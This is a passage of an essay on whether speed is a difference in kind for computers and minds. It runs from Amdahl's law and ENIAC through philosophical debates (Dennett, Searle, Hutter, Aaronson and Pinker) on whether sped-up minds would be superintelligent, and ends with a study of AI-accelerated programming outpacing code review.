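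Amdahl estimated that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary programs did "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which seemed to be serial. A special-purpose system might halve that share, but Amdahl thought it very unlikely that anyone could cut it to a third of its original size. Any number of processors could therefore be at most five to seven times as fast as one. Amdahl also estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the extra switching, and would deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes interfere with each other.

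Amdahl's employer sold large single computers, but Illiac IV, a famous early computer with many processing units, gave some support to the warning. Its designers predicted 1,000 million arithmetic operations a second. According to *Historical Perspective*, it reached 15 million at best. Its builders completed only a quarter of the planned machine, but a quarter of the predicted speed would still have been 250 million.

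Twenty years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021 for three engineering programs on a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs had serial parts of between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

The formula was still correct, but Gustafson had measured speedup on problems that grew with the machine. People who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, such as a finer grid, and wait about as long as before. The divisible part of the work grows with the problem, while the serial part stays roughly the same size. If 0.5 percent of the running time on a machine with 1,024 processors is serial, a single processor would take 0.005 + 0.995 × 1,024, or about 1,019, times as long to solve the same problem.

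ENIAC benefited from larger problems in the same way. Ceruzzi says it took at least a day to set up ENIAC for a typical problem. Weik gives 20 hours for a person with a desk calculator to compute one trajectory, so the person would have finished a single trajectory first. Counting a day's set-up, ENIAC was about 80 times as fast as one person for 100 trajectories and about 1,200 times as fast for 3,000. Gustafson's result helps people who want to do more work in the same time, but not those who need the original small problem solved sooner.

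### Training a modern model on ENIAC

Training a large language model is at the other extreme, a job so large that even ENIAC's speed hardly counts. It means adjusting billions of numbers, over and over, until the model predicts text well. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates what it would have cost in 1946 to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus. The estimate assumes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and an ENIAC that performs 500 a second. That rate is reasonable, since ENIAC took 3 milliseconds to do a multiplication followed by an addition.

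The machines would cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times the world's annual economic output. This estimate covers only building them and powering them for nine years each, at full speed and without breakdowns. FutureTech left out the cost of inventing the methods and collecting the text, so the true cost would be higher.

A single ENIAC would take

10²⁶ ÷ 500 = 2 × 10²³ seconds, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ years,

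which is more than 400,000 times the age of the universe. To finish in nine years would take about 700 trillion ENIACs. At 150 kilowatts each, they would use around 600 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Ceruzzi says ENIAC ran for about twenty hours between tube failures, so roughly ten billion tubes would fail every second.

ENIAC could still train the model "in principle", because it could carry out each individual step. This distinguishes training from tasks that no computer can do in any amount of time, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. But being possible in principle does not mean that anyone could train the model in practice with one ENIAC, or with all the ENIACs that the Earth could hold.

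It also cannot explain why such models arrived when they did. FutureTech puts the cost of the same training at $12 billion with the hardware of 2012 and about $105 million in 2026. Training was possible in principle at all three dates, but only the later prices were affordable to anyone. FutureTech argues that limited hardware held the field back more than a lack of ideas did, since Frank Rosenblatt had described a simple artificial neuron, the perceptron, by 1957. That may underrate the later ideas, but better ideas alone probably could not have made up for so large a gap.

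FutureTech's figures measure the price of an operation, which can fall even if no processor works through a chain of steps any faster. The 2026 estimate uses Nvidia's H100 chip, whose clock runs at just under 2 gigahertz, close to that of the 2002 Dell. The chip can reach 990 trillion operations a second because it does many at once. At 40 percent of that rate, as FutureTech assumes, one chip would need about 8,000 years to train the model. Companies therefore use tens of thousands of chips together, and about 29,000 would finish in 100 days. Updates to the model have to follow one another, but within each update the chips can work on different pieces of text and then combine their results.

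So today's AI models are themselves a case of many machines doing what one machine could not do in time.

### A film on 12,500 slow computers

The film is a simpler test because all the machines can be the same. The Dell slowed to 5,000 operations a second is about 12,400 times too slow for a high-definition film at one addition per pixel. Each such machine can process 166 pixels before the next frame is due, so 12,500 of them, connected and each given its own patch of that size, can finish every frame on time.

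The computers could also divide the work by frame, each taking a whole frame, spending seven minutes on it and then taking another. Together they would have the throughput of a fast machine, but the latency would still be seven minutes. This would be fine for a film, since the audience would wait seven minutes for it to start and then get every frame on schedule. It would be useless for a video call, because each person would hear the other's answer seven minutes late.

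Real films are harder to divide. Compressed video generally uses codes of different lengths, so a computer has to decode one code to find where the next begins. It has to decode them in order, at least until the next point where decoding can start afresh. The computers would also have to exchange pixels whenever something moved from one patch to another. At a more realistic hundred operations per pixel, the job would take about 1.25 million computers, and coordinating them would be hard. But most of the work can still be divided, which is what lets graphics chips process many pixels at once.

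Two of the criteria for a difference in kind give different results for the film. A single full-speed Dell can play it but a single slowed Dell cannot, so the two machines differ in ability. Yet enough slowed Dells together can do the full-speed machine's work, so by Ceruzzi's criterion they differ only in degree. The same is true of ENIAC and the women who calculated firing tables.

Ceruzzi's claim does hold for serial work with a deadline. ENIAC, set up in advance, could predict where a shell with a 60-second flight would land before it landed. No number of people with desk calculators or electromechanical computers could do that. If an electromechanical computer were 500 times slower than ENIAC, it would need about four hours for a trajectory, and adding a second machine would not shorten that time because the two could not split the calculation. But the figure of 500 has no special importance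 here. A machine half as fast as ENIAC would only just have finished within the minute, and one a third as fast would not have.

Ceruzzi mentions this ability only in passing. At the public demonstration in February 1946, reporters watched ENIAC calculate a trajectory in less time than the shell would have taken to reach its target. He calls the comparison silly by modern standards of measuring computer speed. It probably is silly as a measure of speed, but it supports his claim about a different type of machine better than the firing tables do.

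## Whether speed is part of intelligence

If ENIAC had finished calculating a shell's trajectory after the shell landed, the answer would still have been correct. It is less clear whether thinking that is too slow to be useful still counts as thinking. If a computer ran the same program as a human mind at a millionth of the speed, it would reach the same conclusions in the same order, but most would come too late to use. People would disagree about whether it was a slow mind or not a mind at all.

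The question is hard partly because people use "intelligence" for two things. One is performance, or how well a person, animal or machine solves problems and copes with what happens. The other is what goes on inside it, especially whether it understands anything or is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Speed could be essential to performance without affecting understanding.

### Keeping up with the world

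In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He begins with Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that such beings could not have brains, because on a flat surface even five points cannot all be wired to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at a crossing, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could then have any pattern of connections, but its signals would spend much of their time waiting. Such a brain is therefore possible in principle, but it may be too slow for any creature that has to cope with a world like ours.

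The argument has roughly three premises:

1. An intelligent being can look after itself in a changing environment.
2. To do so, it has to work out what matters before events overtake it.
3. A slow enough machine will always be too late, even with a perfect program.

A slow enough machine is therefore not intelligent in this practical sense, because staying alive is a long series of real-time tasks and the machine would fail most of them.

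Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. The slow machine takes eleven and a half days to do one second of the fast machine's thinking, and nine and a half years to get through five minutes of its conversation. Both compute the same thing, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He thinks we may therefore call the fast one "literally a mind" but not the slow one. He attributes the difference to how fast each machine runs compared with the events around it, not to a mysterious new effect that appears at some critical speed.

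Dennett accepts that if everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor without loss. He says that in our universe, the slowed mind would be "worse than moronic". An objector can use his concession against him, because moving the mind from that world to ours would change nothing inside it. A mug that falls off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds here and would take 40 seconds in the slow world, where gravity would have to be 10,000 times weaker. If the same being catches the mug there and misses it here, it is odd to say that the move made it stupid.

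Dennett could reply that intelligence, like camouflage, is a relation to the surroundings. A white hare is well hidden on snow but conspicuous on grass. That position is consistent, but people usually treat intelligence as a property of the person alone. Dennett himself mentions patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains may be "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal", and says that the condition is crippling either way. (He calls it orthostatic hypotension, which is actually a fall in blood pressure on standing up. Doctors call slowed thinking bradyphrenia.) Even if he is right, a lawyer deciding whether such a patient can make a will needs to know whether the patient's thinking is only slow, because someone who reaches a sound decision after twenty minutes is in a very different position from someone who never reaches one. The widely used Wechsler tests score processing speed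 separately from reasoning, but count both towards IQ.

The first premise is also too narrow, since plenty of intelligent work has no deadline. If a mathematician finds a proof in a day, the beer-can machine would find the same proof in about 2,700 years. Dennett has a good argument that a very slow mind would be helpless in our world, but not that it would be stupid.

Dennett also cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, some 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the 1980s. If neurons also compute with the molecules inside them, the true figure would be far higher, and perhaps no electronic computer could match it. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that neurons could not exploit their molecules' speed, because such tiny signals would take too long to spread and grow. Dennett called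 the idea inconclusive at best, yet he was ready to bet a considerable sum that anything with the real-time cleverness of the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars* would be controlled by an organic brain.

The H100 chip performs 990 trillion operations a second, almost exactly Sejnowski's estimate, though an operation on a chip is hardly the same thing as one in a brain. Computers now hold spoken conversations in real time, so Dennett would probably have lost the part of the bet about talking. The part about getting around in the world is harder to judge. Losing the bet would not weaken his main argument, that a mind needs speed, because that argument doesn't depend on computers being too slow.

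### More time for each move

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes the speed of an agent (anything that perceives and acts) from the speed of its environment. If both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same, and nobody could detect the change without an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it can do more thinking between events, so its decisions should improve. Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down. The agent then receives more new information for each decision and has less time to consider it.

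Chess makes these effects easy to calculate, because players can set the clock. Suppose a program examines every possible continuation as far ahead as it has time for, and each position allows about 30 moves. To look four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, the program must examine 30⁴ positions, or 810,000. To look six moves ahead, it must examine 30⁶, or 729 million.

| | Positions examined per second | Time per move | Positions examined per move | Moves seen ahead |
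|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 million | 1 second | 1 million | 4 |
| More time | 1 million | 1,000 seconds | 1 billion | 6 |
| Faster program | 1 billion | 1 second | 1 billion | 6 |
| Faster program, faster clock | 1 billion | 0.001 seconds | 1 million | 4 |

Suppose a chess program can take a pawn with its queen, but the opponent can then capture the queen on the sixth move. A program that searches four moves ahead takes the pawn, and one that searches six does not. With a thousand times as much time, the program can search only one more move for each side, but in this position that saves the queen. Running a thousand times faster has the same effect. If the chess clock speeds up by the same factor, however, the program still searches only four moves ahead and loses its queen.

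Has the program become more intelligent when it leaves the pawn alone? Its rules and knowledge are the same as before. People say a grandmaster plays better, not that she gets cleverer, when she has two hours for a game instead of three minutes. But if a faster processor improved a computer's play by the same amount, most people would call it a stronger chess computer.

One solution is to describe a player's ability as a function of thinking time rather than as a single number. Let *q*(*t*) be the quality of the player's moves after *t* seconds of thought. The same player sped up *k* times then has quality *q*(*kt*), so speed helps only where *q* is still rising. One player may be better at three minutes and another at two hours, so which player is better can depend on the time allowed.

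In noughts and crosses, players can fill the board in at most 362,880 orders. A computer that checked 5,000 a second would finish in 73 seconds, and more speed would not improve its moves. Hutter uses this game to show that intelligence can have an upper limit, and that once players reach it, they differ only in speed and in the information they have. Chess has a limit too, since a perfect strategy exists, but no practical computer could come close to finding it by searching to the end of every game.

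Chess also makes speed look more important than it is, because both players can see the whole board. Hutter points out that if an agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, the agent receives less information for each unit of its own thinking time. A poker player who thinks a thousand times as fast can calculate the odds more carefully, but still won't know what card the opponent is holding.

Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both give the same output for every input. He concludes that it is "non-trivial" to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. That seems right, because the two programs are equally good unless there is a deadline, in which case the faster one may give an answer when the slower one gives none.

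### Definitions without a clock

Someone could try to settle whether speed is part of intelligence by definition. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hutter describes their formal version as a score between zero and one that averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. In this theory the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, however long that takes. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the highest score.

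Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves out speed as well. Choi takes the number of independent outputs a system can produce, *N*, and the length of the system's complete description in bits, *C*, and defines its intelligence density as

log *N*/*C*

A method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers might take 800 bits to write down. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of such numbers, so the method's density, using base-2 logarithms, is about 6.6*n*/800. For ten-digit numbers, that is about 0.08 on both ENIAC and a laptop.

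This measure can even penalise speed. Choi gives 70,000 bits as the size of a table of products for a hundred numbers by a hundred. A calculator that stored the table could handle two digits at a time and would need only a quarter as many look-ups, but its density would be nearly 90 times lower. Choi accepts this sort of result, and says that brains score modestly in any single subject partly because they store so much for the sake of speed. (Choi's main test is whether the density keeps growing as the problems get larger while the system's description stays the same length, and both calculators pass it.)

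These definitions may be useful, but they can't show that speed is irrelevant to intelligence in the ordinary sense, because they leave out time from the start, as does the definition of what a machine can compute.

### The Chinese room

Many people would say that a clever chess program understands nothing, at any speed. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) restates his argument for a similar view. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes according to the rules and hands back answers that a native speaker might have given. He still understands no Chinese, and any computer running the same program would do only what he does. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.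 He is arguing against what he calls strong AI, the view that anything that runs the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, must have a mind.

The room would be very slow. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. Doing one operation a second without sleeping, the man in the room would need more than 6,000 years for each one. Even the Dell, slowed to 5,000 operations a second, would need about fifteen months. The room could therefore pass Turing's test only if the questioner ignored how long the answers took.

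Critics therefore complain that the room is unfair. They could mean that the room doesn't understand because it is so slow, or that it does understand, but too slowly for anyone to recognise this.

A supporter of strong AI can't easily say that the Chinese room is too slow to understand. If having a mind depends only on running the right program, then running it slowly must be enough. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, report that Searle considered speed "strictly irrelevant" because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Searle reasons similarly about parallel computers. One processor working in sequence can do any computation that many processors do at once, so if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computation, the parallel processors don't either.

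Dennett changes strong AI to avoid the problem. In his version, a program gives a machine a mind only if it runs fast enough to control a body through its senses and limbs. The Chinese room clearly fails this condition. The condition is reasonable for performance, but it has strange results for understanding, because a machine could lose its understanding when its surroundings sped up. A woman who knows Chinese may be unable to follow a recording played ten times too fast, but she still knows Chinese.

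Dennett separated two claims that he thought Searle's supporters confused. The first is that no program by itself could produce thoughts that are about anything. The second is that no electronic computer could control a body as swiftly and intelligently as a brain does. Speed bears directly on the second claim, which engineers can test. But Searle told him that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", because a robot might cope perfectly well and still be a "total zombie", with no experiences. Dennett objected that nothing observable would then show who has a mind, and that left-handed people might be zombies for all we could tell. He concluded that Searle's real subject was consciousness. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett named *Fast Thinking* among several articles that Searle had never answered.

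### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland answer Searle with a deliberately bad argument of the same form:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.

It seems to follow that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. To support the third premise, an imaginary critic of the 1860s describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's new theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet makes such waves. Yet the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that Maxwell must be wrong.

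Maxwell was right. The man does make electromagnetic waves, but Churchland and Churchland estimate that the frequency is too low for visible light by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he waves the magnet once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon, while a wave of red light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The man's waves are much too long and too weak for anyone to see. When Maxwell points this out, the critic answers impatiently that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything light is supposed to need.

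The comparison is a good reason to distrust intuitions about extremely slow examples. It does not show that the Chinese room understands Chinese, and Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that it doesn't. They object that he assumes what he needs to prove, that manipulating symbols could never be enough for meaning. They also doubt that ordinary computers will think, but they base this on the computers' performance. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet computers of the time took far longer than people to recognise objects. A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to respond, so when a person recognises a face in half a second, the brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence and must be doing a great deal at once.

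Searle had also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who act as the brain's cells and the connections between them. Churchland and Churchland reply that this would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. But they think that if someone did assemble that many people and copied the brain's connections faithfully, the result would be a large, slow, working brain, and that we should presume it could think. They disagree with Searle about almost everything else in these examples, but neither side thinks that slowness alone would prevent thought.

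Searle objects to comparing programs with light because electromagnetic radiation has physical effects of its own, whereas the symbols in a program are abstract and have none. The same program can run on silicon chips or beer cans, and any physical effects come from the chips or the cans. One can reply that only running programs are said to think. A running program is a physical process, and its effects depend on how fast it runs, as Dennett's twins show. But the effects anyone can demonstrate are on behaviour, which Searle doesn't accept as evidence of understanding.

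The dark room and the Chinese room also differ in what people can check. If the man in the dark room could wave his magnet 450 trillion times a second, the room would glow red. Heinrich Hertz supported Maxwell's theory in the late 1880s by making electromagnetic waves much longer than light and showing that they reflect and bend as light does. If someone sped up the Chinese room, people outside would get their answers sooner, but they would see nothing new that corresponds to the glow, because Searle had already granted that the answers were perfect.

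### Turing's letter of 1951

Choi also cites a 1951 letter to Beatrice Worsley in which Turing called the gap between brains and computers "largely a quantitative matter". According to *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve* (Swinton, 2024), Worsley was a Canadian doctoral student at Cambridge who had spent a few months in Manchester, where Turing worked. The letter is now at the Smithsonian. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) includes a long extract and dates the letter to about June 1951.

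The quotation is accurate, but Turing's claim was narrower than it sounds out of context. In the previous sentence, he predicted that any attempt to draw a sharp line "between what machine and brain can do will fail", so he was comparing their performance. He was also concerned mainly with storage, not speed. He thought a thinking machine would probably need immensely more storage than anyone had, and possibly more than anyone ever would.

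Earlier in the extract, Turing wrote that an enlarged and faster version of the Ferranti computer could in principle calculate how a mechanism made of neurons would behave, or at least produce random samples of its behaviour, as long as people can describe a neuron's behaviour by rules and probabilities. He also acknowledged that engineers might have enough storage and still fail to find the right program. In his 1950 paper, he also required a machine in the imitation game to have storage, speed and a suitable program.

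Turing added that nobody would make a man in this way, and that the machine would "just be another species of the thinking genus". That fits badly with reading him as saying that brains and machines differ only in degree, because animals of the same genus, such as lions and tigers, can still be different in kind. Worsley was looking for a difference in kind. Swinton quotes a letter in which she tells Turing that she is still trying to think of a property of the human mind that his game could not duplicate. She felt that any such property must have something to do with spontaneity.

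### Would a slowed mind feel slow?

If a program is enough for consciousness, a slowed mind would probably not notice that it was slow. Hutter describes people living inside a computer simulation. Speeding up these people and their surroundings together changes nothing for them, but if they can see the outside world, events there seem to slow down, and the people outside look "slower (but not dumber)". If the simulation were slowed instead, outside events would seem to speed up. A five-minute conversation between two simulated people would still feel like five minutes to them, even if nine and a half years passed outside. For one of them to think "this is taking for ever", the program would have to go through different steps, and by assumption the steps are the same.

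This reasoning covers only what the simulated people would think and say. Searle would deny that they had any experiences. If consciousness depends on the physical workings of the brain, as he believes, the speed of those workings might matter. Some processes in the brain may have to happen within a few thousandths of a second of one another, and slowing some of them could destroy the pattern they form.

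Cooling a person slows the brain, and at a body temperature of around 30°C people usually lose consciousness instead of just thinking more slowly. But this is a poor test of the effect of speed, because cold slows some processes more than others and so also changes what the brain does. A fair test would slow every process in the brain by the same factor. The person would then do and say everything as before, only later, including "I was awake the whole time". They would say this whether or not it was true, so we could not learn even from this test whether the slowed brain had been conscious.

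## Whether a faster mind would be a superior kind of mind

If every process in a woman's brain ran a thousand times as fast, she would go through the same steps as before in a thousandth of the time. Whether that would give her a superior kind of mind or only a faster one depends on what she could do with the extra time.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take:

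- A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or group across many general fields.
- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence is an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Running 10,000 times as fast as the person, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four years divided by 10,000 is three and a half hours. At a million times normal speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

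Quality superintelligence is harder to define, because "smarter" must mean something other than faster or more numerous. Bostrom explains it by comparing us with other animals, which lack complex, structured language and plan ahead badly. He doubts that a lack of speed explains this, since the brains of elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than ours. He also thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. If he is right, they differ only in what they can do before that happens, much as two general-purpose computers with enough memory differ only in what they can finish in the time available.

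### The fast-thinking dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and thought that "strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were first cleverly rewired.

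The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), used the dog to argue against the idea that machines will improve their own intelligence exponentially and leave us far behind. People who expect this often point out that silicon is much faster than nerve cells. Walsh replied that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. In humans, at least, intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubted a faster clock could replace them. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but without the runaway growth.

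A dog almost certainly computes fast enough to play chess. Sejnowski put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A dog has roughly a fortieth as many neurons, so the same method gives it about 2.5 × 10¹³, or 5,000 times as many as the Dell of 2002. Desktop computers of that period already played chess at grandmaster level. The estimate is very crude, but it suggests that a dog cannot play because it has no way of representing the board and the rules, so thinking faster would only let it do more of what it already does.

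Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that nobody has done the experiment. He argues that a dog's neural network is very similar to ours, so with thousands of years of training it might learn to play a decent game. He also cites a medical report of a man who was missing most of his brain and had nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are more flexible than they look. But the man had an IQ of 75, and he had grown up with a human brain, though one badly compressed by fluid, so his case is little evidence about dogs.

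Training the dog for thousands of years would also require giving it much more than speed. At a thousand times normal speed, a dog that lives for 13 years would die of old age in less than five days. To train for longer, it would need a body that didn't age, room for all the memories, and a teacher who knew chess and could keep up. Thought experiments about fast minds often include unstated additions like these.

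Yampolskiy's other example is Intel's 286 processor, from the early 1980s, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if someone sped it up. This is true, but a dog can't play chess even slowly, whereas a 286 with the right program and enough memory could eventually recognise a recorded sentence. It would fail at live speech only because it is too slow.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two further replies to Walsh. One is that an AI with more powerful mental representations might overtake humans in quality as well as speed. The other is that engineers who could emulate a brain would start with a human brain, not a dog's.

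The reply about emulation narrows Walsh's argument considerably. The dog example shows that speed can't supply an ability the original mind lacks, but people may not be in the same position. A person can follow written instructions, keep notes and invent a better method, so a sped-up person could use some of the extra time to learn to think differently. That is at least a mild form of Vinge's rewiring. Nobody knows whether some insights are beyond people at any speed, as chess is beyond dogs.

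### Einstein at a thousand times normal speed

In June 2022, Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued about sped-up humans on Aaronson's blog. Pinker thought "superintelligence" had no clear meaning, because intelligence always consists of particular mechanisms for reaching particular goals. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted he couldn't define the word and offered an example instead.

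If the mind is a form of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the same simulation a thousand times as fast. Aaronson thinks that this faster Einstein, given the physics of 1904, would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is about right, since a year of Einstein's work would take just under nine hours and ten years would take less than four days. Aaronson then adds equally fast simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to talk to one another, and thinks they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Almost anyone would then call them superintelligent, and whether people can build them is an engineering question.

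Pinker had two objections to the speed-up. First, he argued that the number of possible theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would make only a "rounding error" of difference. In his view, scientists succeed by looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, which depends on the quality of their thinking. Second, he argued that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because discoveries depend on data from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which would not arrive any faster.

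Aaronson replied that the objection about the size of the search changed the example. A simulation of Einstein would already have Einstein's skill at finding shortcuts before anyone sped it up. Aaronson could have imagined a mind with even better shortcuts, but he wanted to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible.

Aaronson seems to be right here. A thousandfold speed-up would do little for an exhaustive search, but Einstein did not search exhaustively. He found general relativity in about ten years, however many possible theories there were, and the simulation would need only a thousandth of that time. The speed-up would make little difference only if a thousandth of the original time were still hopelessly long. For example, if the next great theory would have taken Einstein ten million years, the simulation would still need ten thousand.

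Pinker also remarked that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker did not think that producing such advice in seconds would make a machine superintelligent. This is a fair warning that a faster mind would make mistakes faster, as well as discoveries. But a mind that transformed physics in a week would still be extraordinary, even if its political judgment were no better than other people's.

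### Whether Einstein would have run out of ideas

The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to Aaronson's post in a comment, imagining a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousand times, this man would probably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great discovery, even though his IQ might have been as high as Einstein's. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius. A faster Einstein might have produced his famous papers within days, but nobody can be confident about how much more he would have achieved.

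Einstein lived for fifty years after 1905, which gives some evidence about what would have followed. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years*, a blog post by a theoretical physicist, points out that he spent decades of that time on a unified theory of physics without making useful progress. At a thousand times normal speed, those fifty years would take 18 days. The simulation would have covered the real Einstein's entire career before the end of January, and nobody can say what it would do for the rest of the year.

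The post goes too far in suggesting that nobody cites Einstein's later work. His 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete, is among his most cited. But the unified theory did fail, and 4gravitons doubts that age was the reason. On this view, Einstein had the right background and temperament for the problems of 1905 to 1915, and the same interests later led him to a theory that was never going to work. (The owners of a simulation could restart it from 1905 and give it other problems, though it would still have the same temperament.)

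The post then concedes the larger point to Aaronson. Einstein working for a hundred years would not have produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, but a large community of physicists did, with new people joining as the problems changed. If the computer simulated a population of scientists and the new geniuses who grew up among them, it would not be limited to one person's habits. Aaronson had similarly told Davis that his own argument did not depend on a lone genius.

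Davis was still unimpressed. He imagined running the whole of human history at a thousand times its normal speed and asked, "So what?" That is a good reply if everyone speeds up together, because then, as Hutter observed, nobody would notice. But Aaronson's community would be living alongside people who still thought at the ordinary rate. In one calendar year, its members could do as much thinking as they would otherwise do in a thousand years.

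The two men returned to the subject a month later. In an essay Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but don't come from any single real mechanism. He also points out that since the 1970s, simple programs have beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits. This weakens another of Yampolskiy's replies to Walsh, that a faster mind would be more intelligent because it would score higher on timed tests.

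Aaronson's answer no longer relied on speed. He now took superintelligence to mean something that surpasses von Neumann as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person, in understanding and insight rather than "mere memory or calculation speed". This is quality superintelligence, and the sped-up Einstein doesn't show that it is possible. Aaronson gave other reasons to think it is, such as that the width of the birth canal had limited the size of human brains.

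### Waiting for the world

Aaronson accepted from the start that his simulated Einstein would experience a very long wait for human physicists to carry out experiments.

| Event | Ordinary time | As experienced at 1,000 times normal speed | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague thinks before answering | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| Bacteria grow overnight in a dish | 12 hours | 1.4 years | about 1,400 years |
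| An experiment runs for a week | 7 days | 19 years | about 19,000 years |
| Doctors follow patients for five years | 5 years | 5,000 years | 5 million years |

How much speed matters depends on whether the necessary data already exist. Another reader of Aaronson's blog, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein's paper. General relativity also had its first success with old data, explaining a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859. So a faster physicist might have saved decades, but the experiments of those decades helped persuade physicists that something was wrong with the old theories. However fast anyone thought, astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to see whether the Sun bends starlight as Einstein predicted.

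Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an event such as an eclipse. In 2022, Aaronson listed original proofs among the things that language models might or might not produce by the end of the decade. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an OpenAI model, many of them written so that a computer can check the proofs. In a field like this, checking can speed up along with thinking. But a trial of whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years will take at least five years, however fast its designer thinks.

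A faster mind could still help by choosing better trials, so that fewer fail. Pinker's conclusion is also compatible with enormous progress, since science could speed up fiftyfold without speeding up a thousandfold.

### What happened when programming got faster

Pinker's general idea that the slow steps will hold back the fast ones is now easier to test, because AI tools have greatly sped up one step in making software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the shared code. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April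 2026.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of this increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither gain was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

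The checking did not speed up in the same way. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

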